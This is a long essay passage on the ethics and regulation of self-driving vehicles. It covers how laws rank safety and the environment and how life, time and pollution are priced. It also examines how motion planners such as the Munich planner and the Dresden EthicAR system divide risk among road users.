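*Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023) reports that an expert group appointed by the European Commission published 20 recommendations in 2020, on subjects such as road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. The first is that automated vehicles should cause less harm than conventional driving. The group also wanted vehicles to compensate for the greater vulnerability of pedestrians and cyclists. It suggested that a car's behaviour in a dilemma can be ethical if it follows from how the car distributes risk all the time, and it did not rank the outcomes of a crash. The environment is not among the group's main subjects and has no rank.

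The EU's binding 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles bans weighting lives by personal characteristics, as the German statute does. It also prohibits prioritizing the lives of a car's occupants over those of people outside. In May 2026 the EU approved such vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles. These must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles. The Act sets no order of priority, and neither aim mentions the environment.

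The United Nations adopted its first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable safety risk and is at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs lists the rules as two regulations, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as Germany and Japan, can use Regulation No. 185. The technical regulation also suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft of the technical regulation set no single performance figure. Manufacturers instead have to make a structured argument,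 backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

These UN standards don't rank the environment against safety. Other UN and EU regulations limit these vehicles' exhaust and noise, but they don't determine whether the software should take a slower route to keep fumes away from a neighbourhood.

### Why a literal reading forbids driving

Reed and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 people about a self-driving bus service and held two workshops. They found broad support for several "red lines", including that such vehicles should not take risks to save time or cut costs. No bus could obey this rule, because slowing from 20 mph to 19 would make it less dangerous to pedestrians, and slowing to 18 would reduce the danger further. If protecting life always came first, the bus would have to keep slowing down until the risk stopped falling, and it might have to stop completely before that happened.

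Keeping the bus parked also has risks, because its passengers may drive themselves and cause more deaths than the bus would have. This is a good reason to run a bus that is safer than the alternatives, but it doesn't justify running it at 20 mph if nearly as many people would ride it at 19.

Strict priority would also mean that the environment almost never affected the planner's choice, even if it ranked just below life. Software calculates risk to many decimal places, so two trajectories hardly ever have equal risk. If one carries a 1.00 in a billion chance of killing someone and another 1.01 in a billion, the planner must choose the first, even if that doubles emissions. The estimates are far too rough for such a difference to mean anything.

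The German rules avoid these problems by applying strict priority only when harm is unavoidable. Strict priority is much easier to defend in those cases, because any sensible set of weights would count a dented car as little beside a life. But the car's most important choice, how fast to drive, comes earlier. Suppose a child steps out 12 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. At 30 km/h the car stops after 8.5 metres, and there is no dilemma. At 50 km/h it hits the child at about 38 km/h. A rule for unavoidable crashes applies only to the faster car, and does not determine whether it should have been driving at 50.

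Ordinary traffic law fills part of this gap. German drivers must leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres when overtaking in towns and 2 metres elsewhere, and must slow down around children. Under the commission's fifth rule, cars should also drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. But the law still allows many speeds and distances, and "as little as possible" raises the problem of the parked bus again.

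### Limits, careful drivers and emergencies

Defenders of putting life first can reply that it means keeping risk below an acceptable level, after which other values may count. The EU's 2022 regulation mentions an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A fleet of 10,000 taxis that each drive 12 hours a day runs for about 44 million hours a year, so at that rate it would kill four or five people annually. The limit allows driving and caps deaths, but whoever sets it decides how many deaths are acceptable in return for transport. A company that has met the limit also has no reason under this rule to reduce deaths further. Engineers can set a similar maximum for the risk of each trajectory.

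Comparing a system with a careful and competent driver avoids the need to set a numerical safety target. Courts have long judged human drivers this way, and the standard still allows vehicles to complete their trips. It is also stricter than a comparison with all drivers, because some of them are drunk or exhausted. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 10 deaths per billion kilometres, but would cause only 4 if they were all careful and competent. A system that causes 7 would reduce harm, as the German code requires, but fail the British standard.

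Nobody has separate crash statistics for careful and competent drivers, so regulators have to estimate how safe these drivers are. A system could also match their overall safety record while killing more cyclists and fewer car passengers. The comparison covers only safety, so it leaves out the exhaust that a petrol car produces even with the most careful driver.

Another reply is to give life strict priority as soon as danger is imminent, while the car can still prevent the crash. Until then, designers could weigh small risks against time and emissions. People drive in a similar way, since drivers don't think about fuel when a child runs into the road. This rule would have kept the two planners inside Mosaic from limiting emergency braking to a comfortable level.

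However, designers would have to decide how likely a danger must be before it counts. If they set that probability too low, the car would have the false alarms Uber feared. An emergency rule also takes effect too late to control how fast the car approached the child. A workable design therefore probably needs both a limit on everyday risk and a rule that puts life first in emergencies. Below that limit, the design still has to weigh lives against other things.

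### When pollution costs lives

Ranking human life above the environment requires designers to tell the two apart, which is difficult with exhaust because it harms both. The European Environment Agency attributed about 48,000 deaths in the EU in 2022 to nitrogen dioxide, of which road traffic is a major source. Crashes killed about 20,600 people on EU roads that year. The two figures are not directly comparable because the pollution estimate comes from statistical models, includes other sources of the gas, and covers many people who were already old or ill.

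Individual victims of pollution can rarely be identified. One exception is Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old with severe asthma who lived near a busy London road and died in 2013. In 2020 a coroner found that air pollution had contributed to her death.

If designers classify exhaust as an environmental matter, strict priority puts it below even the smallest crash risk, although exhaust also shortens lives. If they classify it as a threat to life, strict priority can't rank it against crash risk. Suppose a petrol taxi can either drive past a school or take a detour that spares the pupils its exhaust but adds two kilometres and slightly raises the risk of a crash. Both routes put lives at risk, so the designers have to estimate the expected harm of each. The commission wanted to avoid this kind of forecast when it considered the tanker.

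The code's ninth rule partly supports treating exhaust as a threat to life. It forbids those who create the risks of mobility to sacrifice uninvolved people, and someone asleep beside a main road is not taking part in the traffic. The commission wrote the rule for crashes, and one could object that exposing thousands of people to a tiny risk does not sacrifice any of them. But that objection would also excuse a fleet that passes cyclists too closely, since each pass is very unlikely to kill anyone.

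Treating pollution as a threat to human life would still leave part of the environment unprotected. An oil spill can kill thousands of seabirds without shortening any human life, and a rule based only on human deaths would give those birds no weight.

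## Comparing life, time and pollution in money

To keep its exhaust away from the pupils, the petrol taxi near the school must drive two kilometres further, which slightly raises the risk of a crash and lengthens the passengers' trip. Transport economists compare such effects by converting each into money and adding up the amounts. Governments publish many of the prices these economists use, so a designer can start from those when choosing weights for a cost function.

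### Where the value of a statistical life comes from

The value of a statistical life is the total amount a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and together they would have paid $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the value at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year.

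In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a life by the earnings the victim would have lost, which gave a pensioner's life almost no value. The department now relies on wage studies, as it explains in its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016*. Economists compare jobs with different risks of death, adjust for other differences, and estimate how much more the dangerous jobs pay. If workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year for an extra $1,420 in annual pay, 10,000 of them would together receive $14.2 million for one expected death.

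For its 2013 update, the department found 15 wage studies that used a complete census of fatal injuries at work. It kept nine, whose average was $9.14 million in 2012 dollars, and has since adjusted that figure only for prices and real incomes. It rejected two of the other six because it considered their results, $21.65 million and $36.17 million, implausibly high. Including those two would have raised the average to about $12.7 million. The department may have been right to exclude them, but doing so lowered the official value of a life by more than a quarter.

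Wage studies assume that workers know how dangerous their jobs are and could have chosen others. Surveys avoid this assumption by asking people what they would pay for safety, but the amounts they give often don't rise in proportion to the reduction in risk. Wage studies are also difficult to apply to automated cars, because the workers received extra pay for the danger, while a pedestrian put at risk to save a passenger time receives nothing.

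The department applies one value to everyone, whatever their age, income or means of travel. It describes the figure as a price for reducing risk and "not the valuation of life as such". It also limits the figure to small risks, because someone who would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death cannot pay $7.1 million to avoid a 50% chance. Goodall's warning about near-certain deaths depends on a similar distinction.

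The department's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis for the BUILD Discretionary Grant Program* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a $50 million bridge over a railway line, replacing a level crossing where seven people have died in ten years. At the 2024 value of a statistical life, $13.7 million, preventing deaths at that rate is worth $9.59 million a year. Sparing 1,000 cars a day a two-minute wait is worth another $403,155 a year. Over ten years, with later sums discounted by 7% a year, the benefits are 1.4 times the cost. They would exceed the cost at any value of a statistical life above about $9.6 million, but the time savings alone would cover less than 6% of it.

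### Official prices for time and pollution

In that example, an hour of a traveller's time is worth $21.80. *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (White, 2016) explains how the department derives such figures. The department values an hour of business travel at what the employer pays for an hour of the traveller's work, including benefits and taxes, and an hour of personal travel at a set percentage of the median household's hourly income.

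A passenger who can work on the way gains less from arriving early, so the department expects saving that passenger's time to be worth less. Automated cars turn drivers into passengers, so a manufacturer that bases its value of time on studies of drivers will probably design its cars to put too much weight on saving time.

The department also counts every saved minute equally, whether a traveller saves one or sixty. Some research suggests that people gain almost nothing from very small savings. White answers that nobody has found a reliable threshold, and that large changes in travel time consist of many small ones.

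The social cost of carbon is economists' estimate of the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide will do while it stays in the atmosphere. American agencies began using such estimates in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, gives two prices for a tonne emitted in 2026, €350 and €1,000, in its *UBA-Empfehlung zu den Klimakosten* (2026). The €1,000 price gives the welfare of future generations the same weight as that of people alive today. The €350 price discounts future welfare by 1% a year, so a loss a century away counts for about 37% of the same loss now. Better climate science could not settle which price is right, because they differ in how much weight they give to future welfare. The agency's *Climate action pays off* describes its cost rates as approximate values that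 show the order of magnitude of the damage.

Governments within one country can also set different prices. California's transport department, Caltrans (2026), has compared its own prices with the federal ones. The pollutant prices are per short ton (907 kilograms), and some of California's vary by region.

| Effect | Federal price | California's price |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of personal travel | $21.80 | $16.45 (in 2021 dollars) |
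| Carbon dioxide | $0 | $48 |
| Nitrogen oxides | $19,958 | $15,100–69,200 |
| Fine particles (PM2.5) | $971,333 | $0 |
| Particles up to 10 micrometres (PM10) | $0 | $116,700–566,800 |

California lists fine particles at zero but still prices them through its value for PM10, which includes them. The federal zero for carbon dioxide has no such explanation.

### A choice of speed

Suppose an automated electric car has to cover 100 kilometres of motorway at either 100 or 110 km/h. All the inputs are illustrative except the official value of a life. The passenger's time is worth $20 an hour. At 100 km/h, such cars cause 5 deaths per billion kilometres, and deaths rise with the fourth power of speed. That rule comes from research on how road deaths change with the average speed of traffic, so it may not fit a single automated car well.

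The faster trip takes 54.5 minutes instead of 60:

value of time saved = 5.45 / 60 × $20 = $1.82

added deaths = 100 × 5 / 1,000,000,000 × (1.1⁴ − 1) = 0.00000023205

cost of added risk = 0.00000023205 × $14,200,000 = $3.30

At the official value of a life, the car should drive at 100. Dividing the $1.82 by the added deaths gives about $7.8 million, the value of a life at which the two speeds are equally good. A manufacturer that accepts these inputs and chooses 110 therefore values a life at no more than that. A company that valued a life at $1 million would make the same choice. Bontempi's method also works backwards from behaviour, but uses very small changes in speed. If the car could also have driven at 109, choosing 110 would imply a maximum of about $6.4 million.

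Carbon emissions add to the cost of the faster trip. If it uses another 1.9 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and generating each kilowatt-hour emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide, the car causes 0.76 kilograms of extra emissions. At $200 a tonne, these cost $0.15, and the ceiling falls from $7.8 million to about $7.2 million.

Carbon barely affects the choice because each trip adds so little. The car would have to make more than 1,300 such trips to cause one extra tonne of emissions, and the carbon price would have to reach about $2,400 a tonne before carbon alone cancelled out the passenger's gain. Over a fleet, both the emissions and the risk of death add up. Over 10 million trips, driving at 110 would add 7,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide, worth $1.5 million, and between two and three deaths, worth $33 million.

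A small cost can still decide a close case. If the passenger's time were worth $37 an hour, the time saved would be worth $3.36, slightly more than the added risk, but the cost of the carbon would still make 100 the better choice. With carbon priced at $1,000 a tonne, roughly the higher German figure, the ceiling in the original example falls to about $4.6 million. If automated cars became safe enough to cause only 1 death per billion kilometres, the carbon would cost almost a quarter as much as the added risk instead of a twentieth, although the time saved would outweigh both.

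Other assumptions matter at least as much as carbon. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $0.29, nearly twice the cost of its carbon. If the passenger can work or sleep on the way and values time at only $10 an hour, the ceiling is $3.9 million even before counting carbon or electricity. A taxi returning empty saves no passenger time, so its owner would need another reason to drive it at 110.

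### When governments change their prices

The federal price of carbon fell to zero for political as well as technical reasons. Under President Biden, the government had used $190 a ton, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*. In May 2025, Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to stop pricing greenhouse gases except in the rare cases where the law plainly requires it (*Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, 2025). Clark argued that such prices mislead the public because they depend on a disputed discount rate and uncertain forecasts of population, growth and technology. The two German prices show that those uncertainties are real. But Clark also listed as uncertain whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which climate science has settled. The economist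 Michael Greenstone, quoted by Friedman, replied that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a similar change in January 2026, in a rule on gas turbines. It stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, though it would still count the tons of emissions. The agency said it had presented past estimates as more precise than the science supported, especially when it published single figures. It also doubted the benefits of making air cleaner than national standards require, and objected to counting these benefits in rules aimed at other pollutants, where they often made up most of the total benefits.

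Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) answer each of these points in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. They write that the agency had published ranges and probability distributions alongside its single figures for decades. Expert panels had repeatedly found that fine particles cause early deaths, and that the evidence supports counting benefits even at low concentrations. Compliance costs are uncertain too, yet the agency kept publishing them in dollars and discussed their uncertainty in only six lines.

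That last point seems decisive. Uncertainty is a good reason to publish a range, but it can't justify leaving out only one side of a comparison. The sums are large. The agency had estimated that its 2024 standard on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032.

An EPA spokeswoman told Carrier Management that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering". Legally, she has a point. *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that Congress wrote most of the Clean Air Act so that the agency sets limits without weighing industry's costs against the monetary value of health. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that the agency may not consider costs when setting national air quality standards. In a cost function, however, a harm with no assigned number adds nothing to the score, even if the designers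 considered it.

The federal government was inconsistent. In February 2026, the transport department still recommended pricing fine particles and nitrogen oxides in applications for road and rail grants. The EPA expected its turbine rule to cut nitrogen oxides by 15 to 296 tons in 2032. At the transport department's price, that reduction would be worth $0.3 million to $5.9 million, though a ton of nitrogen oxides from a power plant may do more or less harm than a ton from a car.

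Later that month, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) withdrew its 2024 guidance, which had valued a child's life at about $26 million, twice the value of an adult's. Trumka, then a commissioner, had welcomed the higher figure in *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value We Place on Saving Children's Lives* because he expected it to lead to more protective rules. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the commission objected that the evidence came from only four surveys, two of them conducted outside the United States, and that the surveys had asked about deaths from illness instead of product accidents. It also considered it arbitrary to halve a person's value at age 18, and feared that courts would overturn rules based on the higher figure.

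The evidence looks thin, and some of the criticism came from a co-author of the research behind the guidance. Even with the guidance withdrawn, an automated car can justify slowing down on a school street because children are more likely to run into the road, without putting a higher price on their lives.

Designers who use official prices should record each price's source, its base year, and what they will do if the government withdraws it. A car whose carbon price came directly from federal guidance would have stopped giving weight to emissions in May 2025, although the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide had not changed.

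### Averted deaths and oil spills at sea

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, uses a procedure called Formal Safety Assessment to compare costs and risks. *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026), by IACS, an association of the bodies that inspect and classify ships, traces the idea to a British proposal of 1993. The IMO approved its first guidelines in 2002 and has revised them several times since.

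Analysts calculate two ratios for each proposed safety measure, which IACS sets out in *Editorial changes to the Revised FSA Guidelines* (2024):

gross cost of averting a fatality = added cost / reduction in expected deaths

net cost of averting a fatality = (added cost − economic benefit) / reduction in expected deaths

Suppose a better collision-avoidance system for a partly autonomous tanker costs $600,000 over the ship's life and prevents 0.1 expected deaths, mostly on smaller boats. Its gross cost is $6 million per death prevented. If it also saves $400,000 in repairs, its net cost is $2 million per death prevented. Earlier versions of the guidelines gave $3 million as an illustrative limit, which the system would meet only on net cost. Both costs are well below the American road value of $14.2 million.

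For oil, the 2018 guidelines offered a formula based on past spills. In 2009 dollars, a spill of V tonnes costs

67,275 × V^0.5893

A 10-tonne spill therefore costs about $261,000, or $26,000 a tonne, and a 1,000-tonne spill costs about $3.9 million, or $3,900 a tonne. If the tanker's new system lowers the chance of a 1,000-tonne spill by two percentage points, the reduction is worth about $79,000. Counting that benefit would reduce the net cost to $1.2 million per averted death.

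The price per tonne falls as spills get larger because large clean-ups cost less per tonne, not because each extra tonne does less harm to wildlife. The formula is based on clean-up costs and compensation, so it leaves out damage that nobody cleaned up or claimed for. The guidelines let analysts increase the result because people may be willing to pay more to prevent a spill than it costs to deal with one.

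The European Maritime Safety Agency lists a similar ratio for the climate, the cost of averting a tonne of carbon-dioxide-equivalent heating. With separate ratios for deaths, oil and carbon, analysts can compare safety measures without converting every harm into money. But to decide whether a measure is worth its cost, they need a limit for each ratio, and a limit of $3 million per death averted puts a price on reducing risk to life.

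### Whether life and nature can have a price

Some philosophers think that certain values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. Joseph Raz proposed a test for this. Suppose a town has to choose between keeping an old wood and building a bypass through it, and residents find neither option better. If the two were exactly equal in value, saving each driver one more second would make the bypass the better choice. Most residents would probably still be undecided, which suggests that the options were never equal. Putting a price on the wood would then impose an exact exchange rate that isn't part of people's values.

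One reply is that the residents may not know. Someone holding two similar stones may be unable to tell which is heavier, even after a gram is added to one of them, although both stones have a weight. This reply is more convincing for travel time, which people trade for money every day, than for a wood that nobody has ever bought or sold.

Raz also argued that refusing to trade some things for money is part of valuing them, so a person who would give up a friend for the right sum does not understand friendship. People may feel the same about a child's safety, and Arnold & Porter suggest that Congress largely avoided pricing health in the Clean Air Act partly because society recoils from doing so. But Congress still needed limits on pollution, and setting any limit above zero means accepting some harm.

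The best defence of pricing starts from the fact that every speed a car can travel at trades time against risk, whether or not anyone has calculated the rate. Publishing the rate lets people see the trade-off and object to it. Someone who believes life and time are incommensurable can answer that a rate calculated afterwards is only a by-product of decisions made for other reasons. Designers might slow the car near a school out of a duty to children and let it drive faster on a motorway, without endorsing any price or being inconsistent. That is fair, but the people exposed to the risk still have an interest in knowing the rate.

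A city saves more lives by spending money where it prevents the most deaths. If barriers on one road prevent a death for every $2 million and rebuilding another road prevents one for every $20 million, then $20 million could save ten people on the first road or one on the second. Defenders of pricing also count this as a benefit of pricing, but the city can make this choice without a price on life, by comparing the deaths each project prevents per dollar, as in the maritime ratios. It needs a price only to decide how much to spend in total, or to weigh deaths against something else, such as delay.

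Pricing a risk also doesn't determine who should bear it. In the speed example, the passenger gets the whole $1.82, while some of the added danger falls on people in other cars. Even if the benefits of the faster trip had exceeded its costs, those people could reasonably ask why they should take a risk for someone else's benefit without being paid.

Designers can avoid part of the dispute by publishing the break-even value instead of choosing a price. With the inputs above, people who value a life at $9 million and people who value it at $20 million would all choose 100 km/h over 110. Even someone who thinks a life has no price can judge whether preventing a death is worth more than $7.8 million of other people's time, though they would find it harder to keep saying yes as the car slowed down. If the fourth-power rule held at low speeds, slowing from 51 km/h to 50 on that motorway would be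 worthwhile only to someone who valued a life at more than about $300 million.

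## Dividing risk among road users in motion planning

The German research institute bidt points out that choosing how much distance an automated car keeps from a cyclist implicitly means deciding what counts as a fair distribution of risk. Engineers who want to make that decision explicitly need a separate estimate of each person's risk and a rule for combining the estimates.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) offered both in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. They built their planner at the Technical University of Munich, and later researchers have mostly either borrowed from it or criticized it.

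### The Munich planner

At each time step, the planner generates many candidate trajectories and estimates the risk each one creates for every nearby road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path, with a bell-shaped spread of other possible positions around it, and the planner uses this prediction to calculate the probability of a collision.

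Harm runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the probability of a serious injury. It depends mainly on how much the crash changes a person's speed. If A and B collide, the change for A is

change in A's speed = mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B) × closing speed

closing speed = √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

where v_A and v_B are their speeds and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 14 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist riding at 5, who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle. The closing speed is 9 metres per second. The cyclist's speed changes by about 8.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. An S-shaped curve then converts the change into harm:

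harm = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × change in speed − c_area))

The researchers fitted the constants to American crash records, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and people without protection. The last constant depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. They left out age, sex and all property damage.

A road user's risk for the whole trajectory is the highest value that crash probability times harm reaches at any moment. Adding up the values from every moment would count the same possible crash many times. But with the maximum, driving close beside a cyclist for three seconds counts as no riskier than doing so for one.

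The planner then sorts the trajectories into four validity levels and chooses only from the best level that contains any. A fully valid trajectory must stay below the maximum acceptable risk, which the car may exceed only if it has no alternative. In one example, overtaking a cyclist would exceed this limit, so the car stays behind, no matter how much time overtaking would save the passenger. Among valid trajectories, the planner picks the one with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and mobility. If none is valid, it considers only the risk cost. Safety therefore gets strict priority in an emergency but not in ordinary driving, much as in the German ethics code.

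### Four principles in one formula

The risk cost has four terms:

risk cost = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

J_B is the average risk of all the road users the car has detected, so minimising it minimises total risk. J_E is the average difference in risk across all pairs of people, and is zero when everyone's risk is equal. J_M, which protects the worst-off, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on the trajectory, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1. J_R makes the risk of people responsible for the danger count for less. It multiplies each person's risk by a responsibility score, which is at least 0 and below 1, and adds up the results.

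In the published version of this formula, equation 7, the last term misprints J_R as J_B, so the first and last terms would cancel and total risk would not count. The definition of J_R seems to have a more dangerous error, because unlike J_B, it does not divide by the number of road users as printed. With two road users, each person's risk has a weight of 0.5 in J_B. Someone with a responsibility score of 0.6 would then have a weight of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so these two terms would reward the planner for endangering that person. Geisslinger and colleagues say that the planner must never try to endanger anyone, so J_R presumably needs the same division.

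The worst-off term is also hard to balance against the others because it ignores probability. A possible harm of 0.5 would far outweigh risks of a few thousandths. Engineers would have to raise that harm to a power of about 7.6 to bring it down to 0.005.

### A close pass, a wide pass or a wait

The example below uses invented risks to show how the first two terms work when the car behind the cyclist has three options. It gives both terms a weight of 1 and leaves out the worst-off and responsibility terms.

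| Trajectory | Car's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average (J_B) | Difference (J_E) | Risk cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| Wide pass | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0045 | 0.001 | 0.0055 |
| Staying behind | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |

Staying behind has a risk cost 0.0045 lower than the wide pass. The car therefore waits only if the delay adds less than 0.0045 to its other costs. A planner that counted only the car's risk would rate the close pass as safe as waiting and would choose it to save time. Average risk alone makes the wide pass's cost just 0.0005 lower than the close pass's, and the equality term widens that gap by 0.007.

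The maximum acceptable risk can override all of this. A limit of 0.006 would rule out the close pass, and a limit of 0.004 would also rule out the wide pass, which exposes the cyclist to a risk of 0.005.

However, the equality term can make the planner choose a trajectory that is worse for one person and better for no one. Suppose the road is wider and the car can make the wide pass at a risk to itself of only 0.001, while the cyclist's risk stays at 0.005. The risk cost is now 0.003 + 0.004 = 0.007, compared with 0.0055 for the original wide pass, so the planner would choose the original pass even though it is more dangerous for the passenger and no safer for the cyclist. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. If the safest of n people takes on a small extra risk x, the average rises by x/n and the inequality term falls by 2x/n. The problem therefore arises whenever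 the weight on equality is more than half the weight on total risk, as it was when Geisslinger and colleagues gave all their principles equal weights in their tests. Engineers could use a smaller weight, or discard any trajectory that is worse for someone and better for no one.

Averaging also causes a problem. Suppose eight more people are standing on a distant pavement, in no danger from any of the three options. The planner now averages over ten people instead of two, and the advantage of waiting over the wide pass shrinks from 0.0045 to about 0.002. A shorter delay would now be enough to make the car overtake, although the cyclist is in just as much danger as before. The researchers averaged so that the size of each term would not depend on how many people were nearby. That is reasonable for comparing the four principles with one another, but it is a mistake when the result is weighed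 against a delay, which does not shrink as more people are counted.

### Lower risks and similar injuries

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenes from cities, country roads and motorways. Some were recordings of real traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. The researchers compared their planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

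Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest values for each group of road users. For pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, these values were much lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the car's own risk was similar.

The simulations provide better evidence that the ethical planner reduces the risks it calculates than that it prevents injuries. In the crashes that occurred, total harm to vulnerable road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in their risk model and the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but the first is worrying because a planner can divide risk fairly only if its risk estimates are roughly right.

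Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise planners for considering risk only from the car's perspective. They argue that the Munich planner ignores that one road user may suffer much more than another in the same crash, and that one may be less sure of what the other will do. The first criticism seems wrong, since the harm formula uses mass and treats unprotected people separately. The second is fair, because a car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may predict exactly where both vehicles are going, while the other driver doesn't know it is there.

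In one simulation, a planner that considered risk from both its own car's and other people's points of view merged into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well. When they could not, it slowed down and took a larger gap. A purely altruistic planner, which counted only the risk from other people's points of view, did worst overall because it put its own car in much more danger without consistently making the others much safer.

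### The Dresden system

In the Munich planner, engineers choose how heavily risk counts and then find out how much risk results. Engineers can instead set a limit on risk in advance. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes this approach in EthicAR, the system from the Technical University of Dresden that stayed behind a cyclist when other planners steered out. EthicAR learns by trial and error in simulation.

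EthicAR earns reward for keeping to a desired speed, making progress and driving smoothly. Reaching the destination earns 25 points, hitting a vehicle costs 10, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist costs 15. Separately, the training software calculates a risk cost from the Munich terms for total risk, equality and the worst-off, all with the same weight. There is no responsibility term. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected risk cost of a drive within the limit. The software combines the two in one score:

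score = reward − λ × (risk cost − limit)

The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, sets how heavily risk is weighted during training. The training software raises λ while the risk cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the risk cost is below the limit, though never below zero.

In an invented example, brisk driving earns 20 points with a risk of 1.2, cautious driving earns 17 with a risk of 0.5, and the risk limit is 0.6. Each option's score is its points minus λ × (risk − limit). When λ is 0, brisk driving scores higher, but it breaks the limit, so λ rises. When λ reaches 5, brisk driving scores 17 and cautious driving scores 17.5. The scores are equal when λ is about 4.3, because the 3 extra points from brisk driving then equal the penalty for its extra 0.7 of risk. If the limit were 1.2, brisk driving would meet it, so λ could stay at 0 and brisk driving would still score higher.

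An auditor who obtained the final λ would know how much reward the car gives up to avoid one more unit of risk. But the limit applies to expected risk, so the car can meet it even if a few drives are very dangerous, as long as many others are safe. The Munich planner avoids this problem by applying its maximum acceptable risk to each trajectory separately.

Li and Okhrin trained the system on 1,300 scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, recorded in six American cities, and tested it on 75 others. Nearly all moments in ordinary traffic carry almost no risk, so the training software replayed the rare dangerous ones more often. The researchers also trained versions without this replay, without a memory of earlier moments, and without a separate limit, as well as selfish versions, whose risk cost included only the car's own risk, and a standard version with no risk cost. These were the average risks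 in the test scenes.

| System | Limit | Risk to others | Car's own risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 1.0 | 0.119 | 0.025 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.031 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.75 | 0.157 | 0.044 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.031 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.029 |

With the strictest limit, the ethical version reduced the risk to others by 82% compared with the standard version. The selfish version achieved about nine-tenths of that reduction, presumably because a car that avoids crashes to protect itself also avoids hitting other people. So most of the benefit came from considering risk at all, with a smaller part from considering who bore it. Adding the ethical risk cost to the reward, without a separate limit, lowered the risk to others to 0.158.

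Li and Okhrin also conclude that protecting others makes the car itself safer, since the car's own risk was lower in the ethical version at two of the three limits. That may be true, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the same limit is probably stricter for the ethical version than for the selfish one. The ethical risk cost includes the risk to other people, which is usually larger than the car's own.

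The training also made pedestrians and cyclists easier to predict than they are on a real street, because the software calculated their risk from the paths they actually took in the recordings, with some random noise added.

A more serious gap is that the software ignores the risk of close passes. To save computing time, it first checks whether the car and the other road user would overlap if both followed their expected paths, and if not, it sets the probability of a collision to zero. A pass that should miss a cyclist by 20 centimetres therefore adds nothing to the risk cost. EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist in the test scene, but it may have done so more because of the dense oncoming traffic than because the cyclist needed space.

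### Giving road users different claims

Both systems treat a given amount of risk as equally bad whoever bears it, apart from the Munich planner's adjustment for responsibility. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) propose a different approach, Ethical Valence Theory. In their theory, every road user has a moral claim on the car not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how much society values protecting people like them. A "moral profile" determines how the car weighs its passengers against everyone else.

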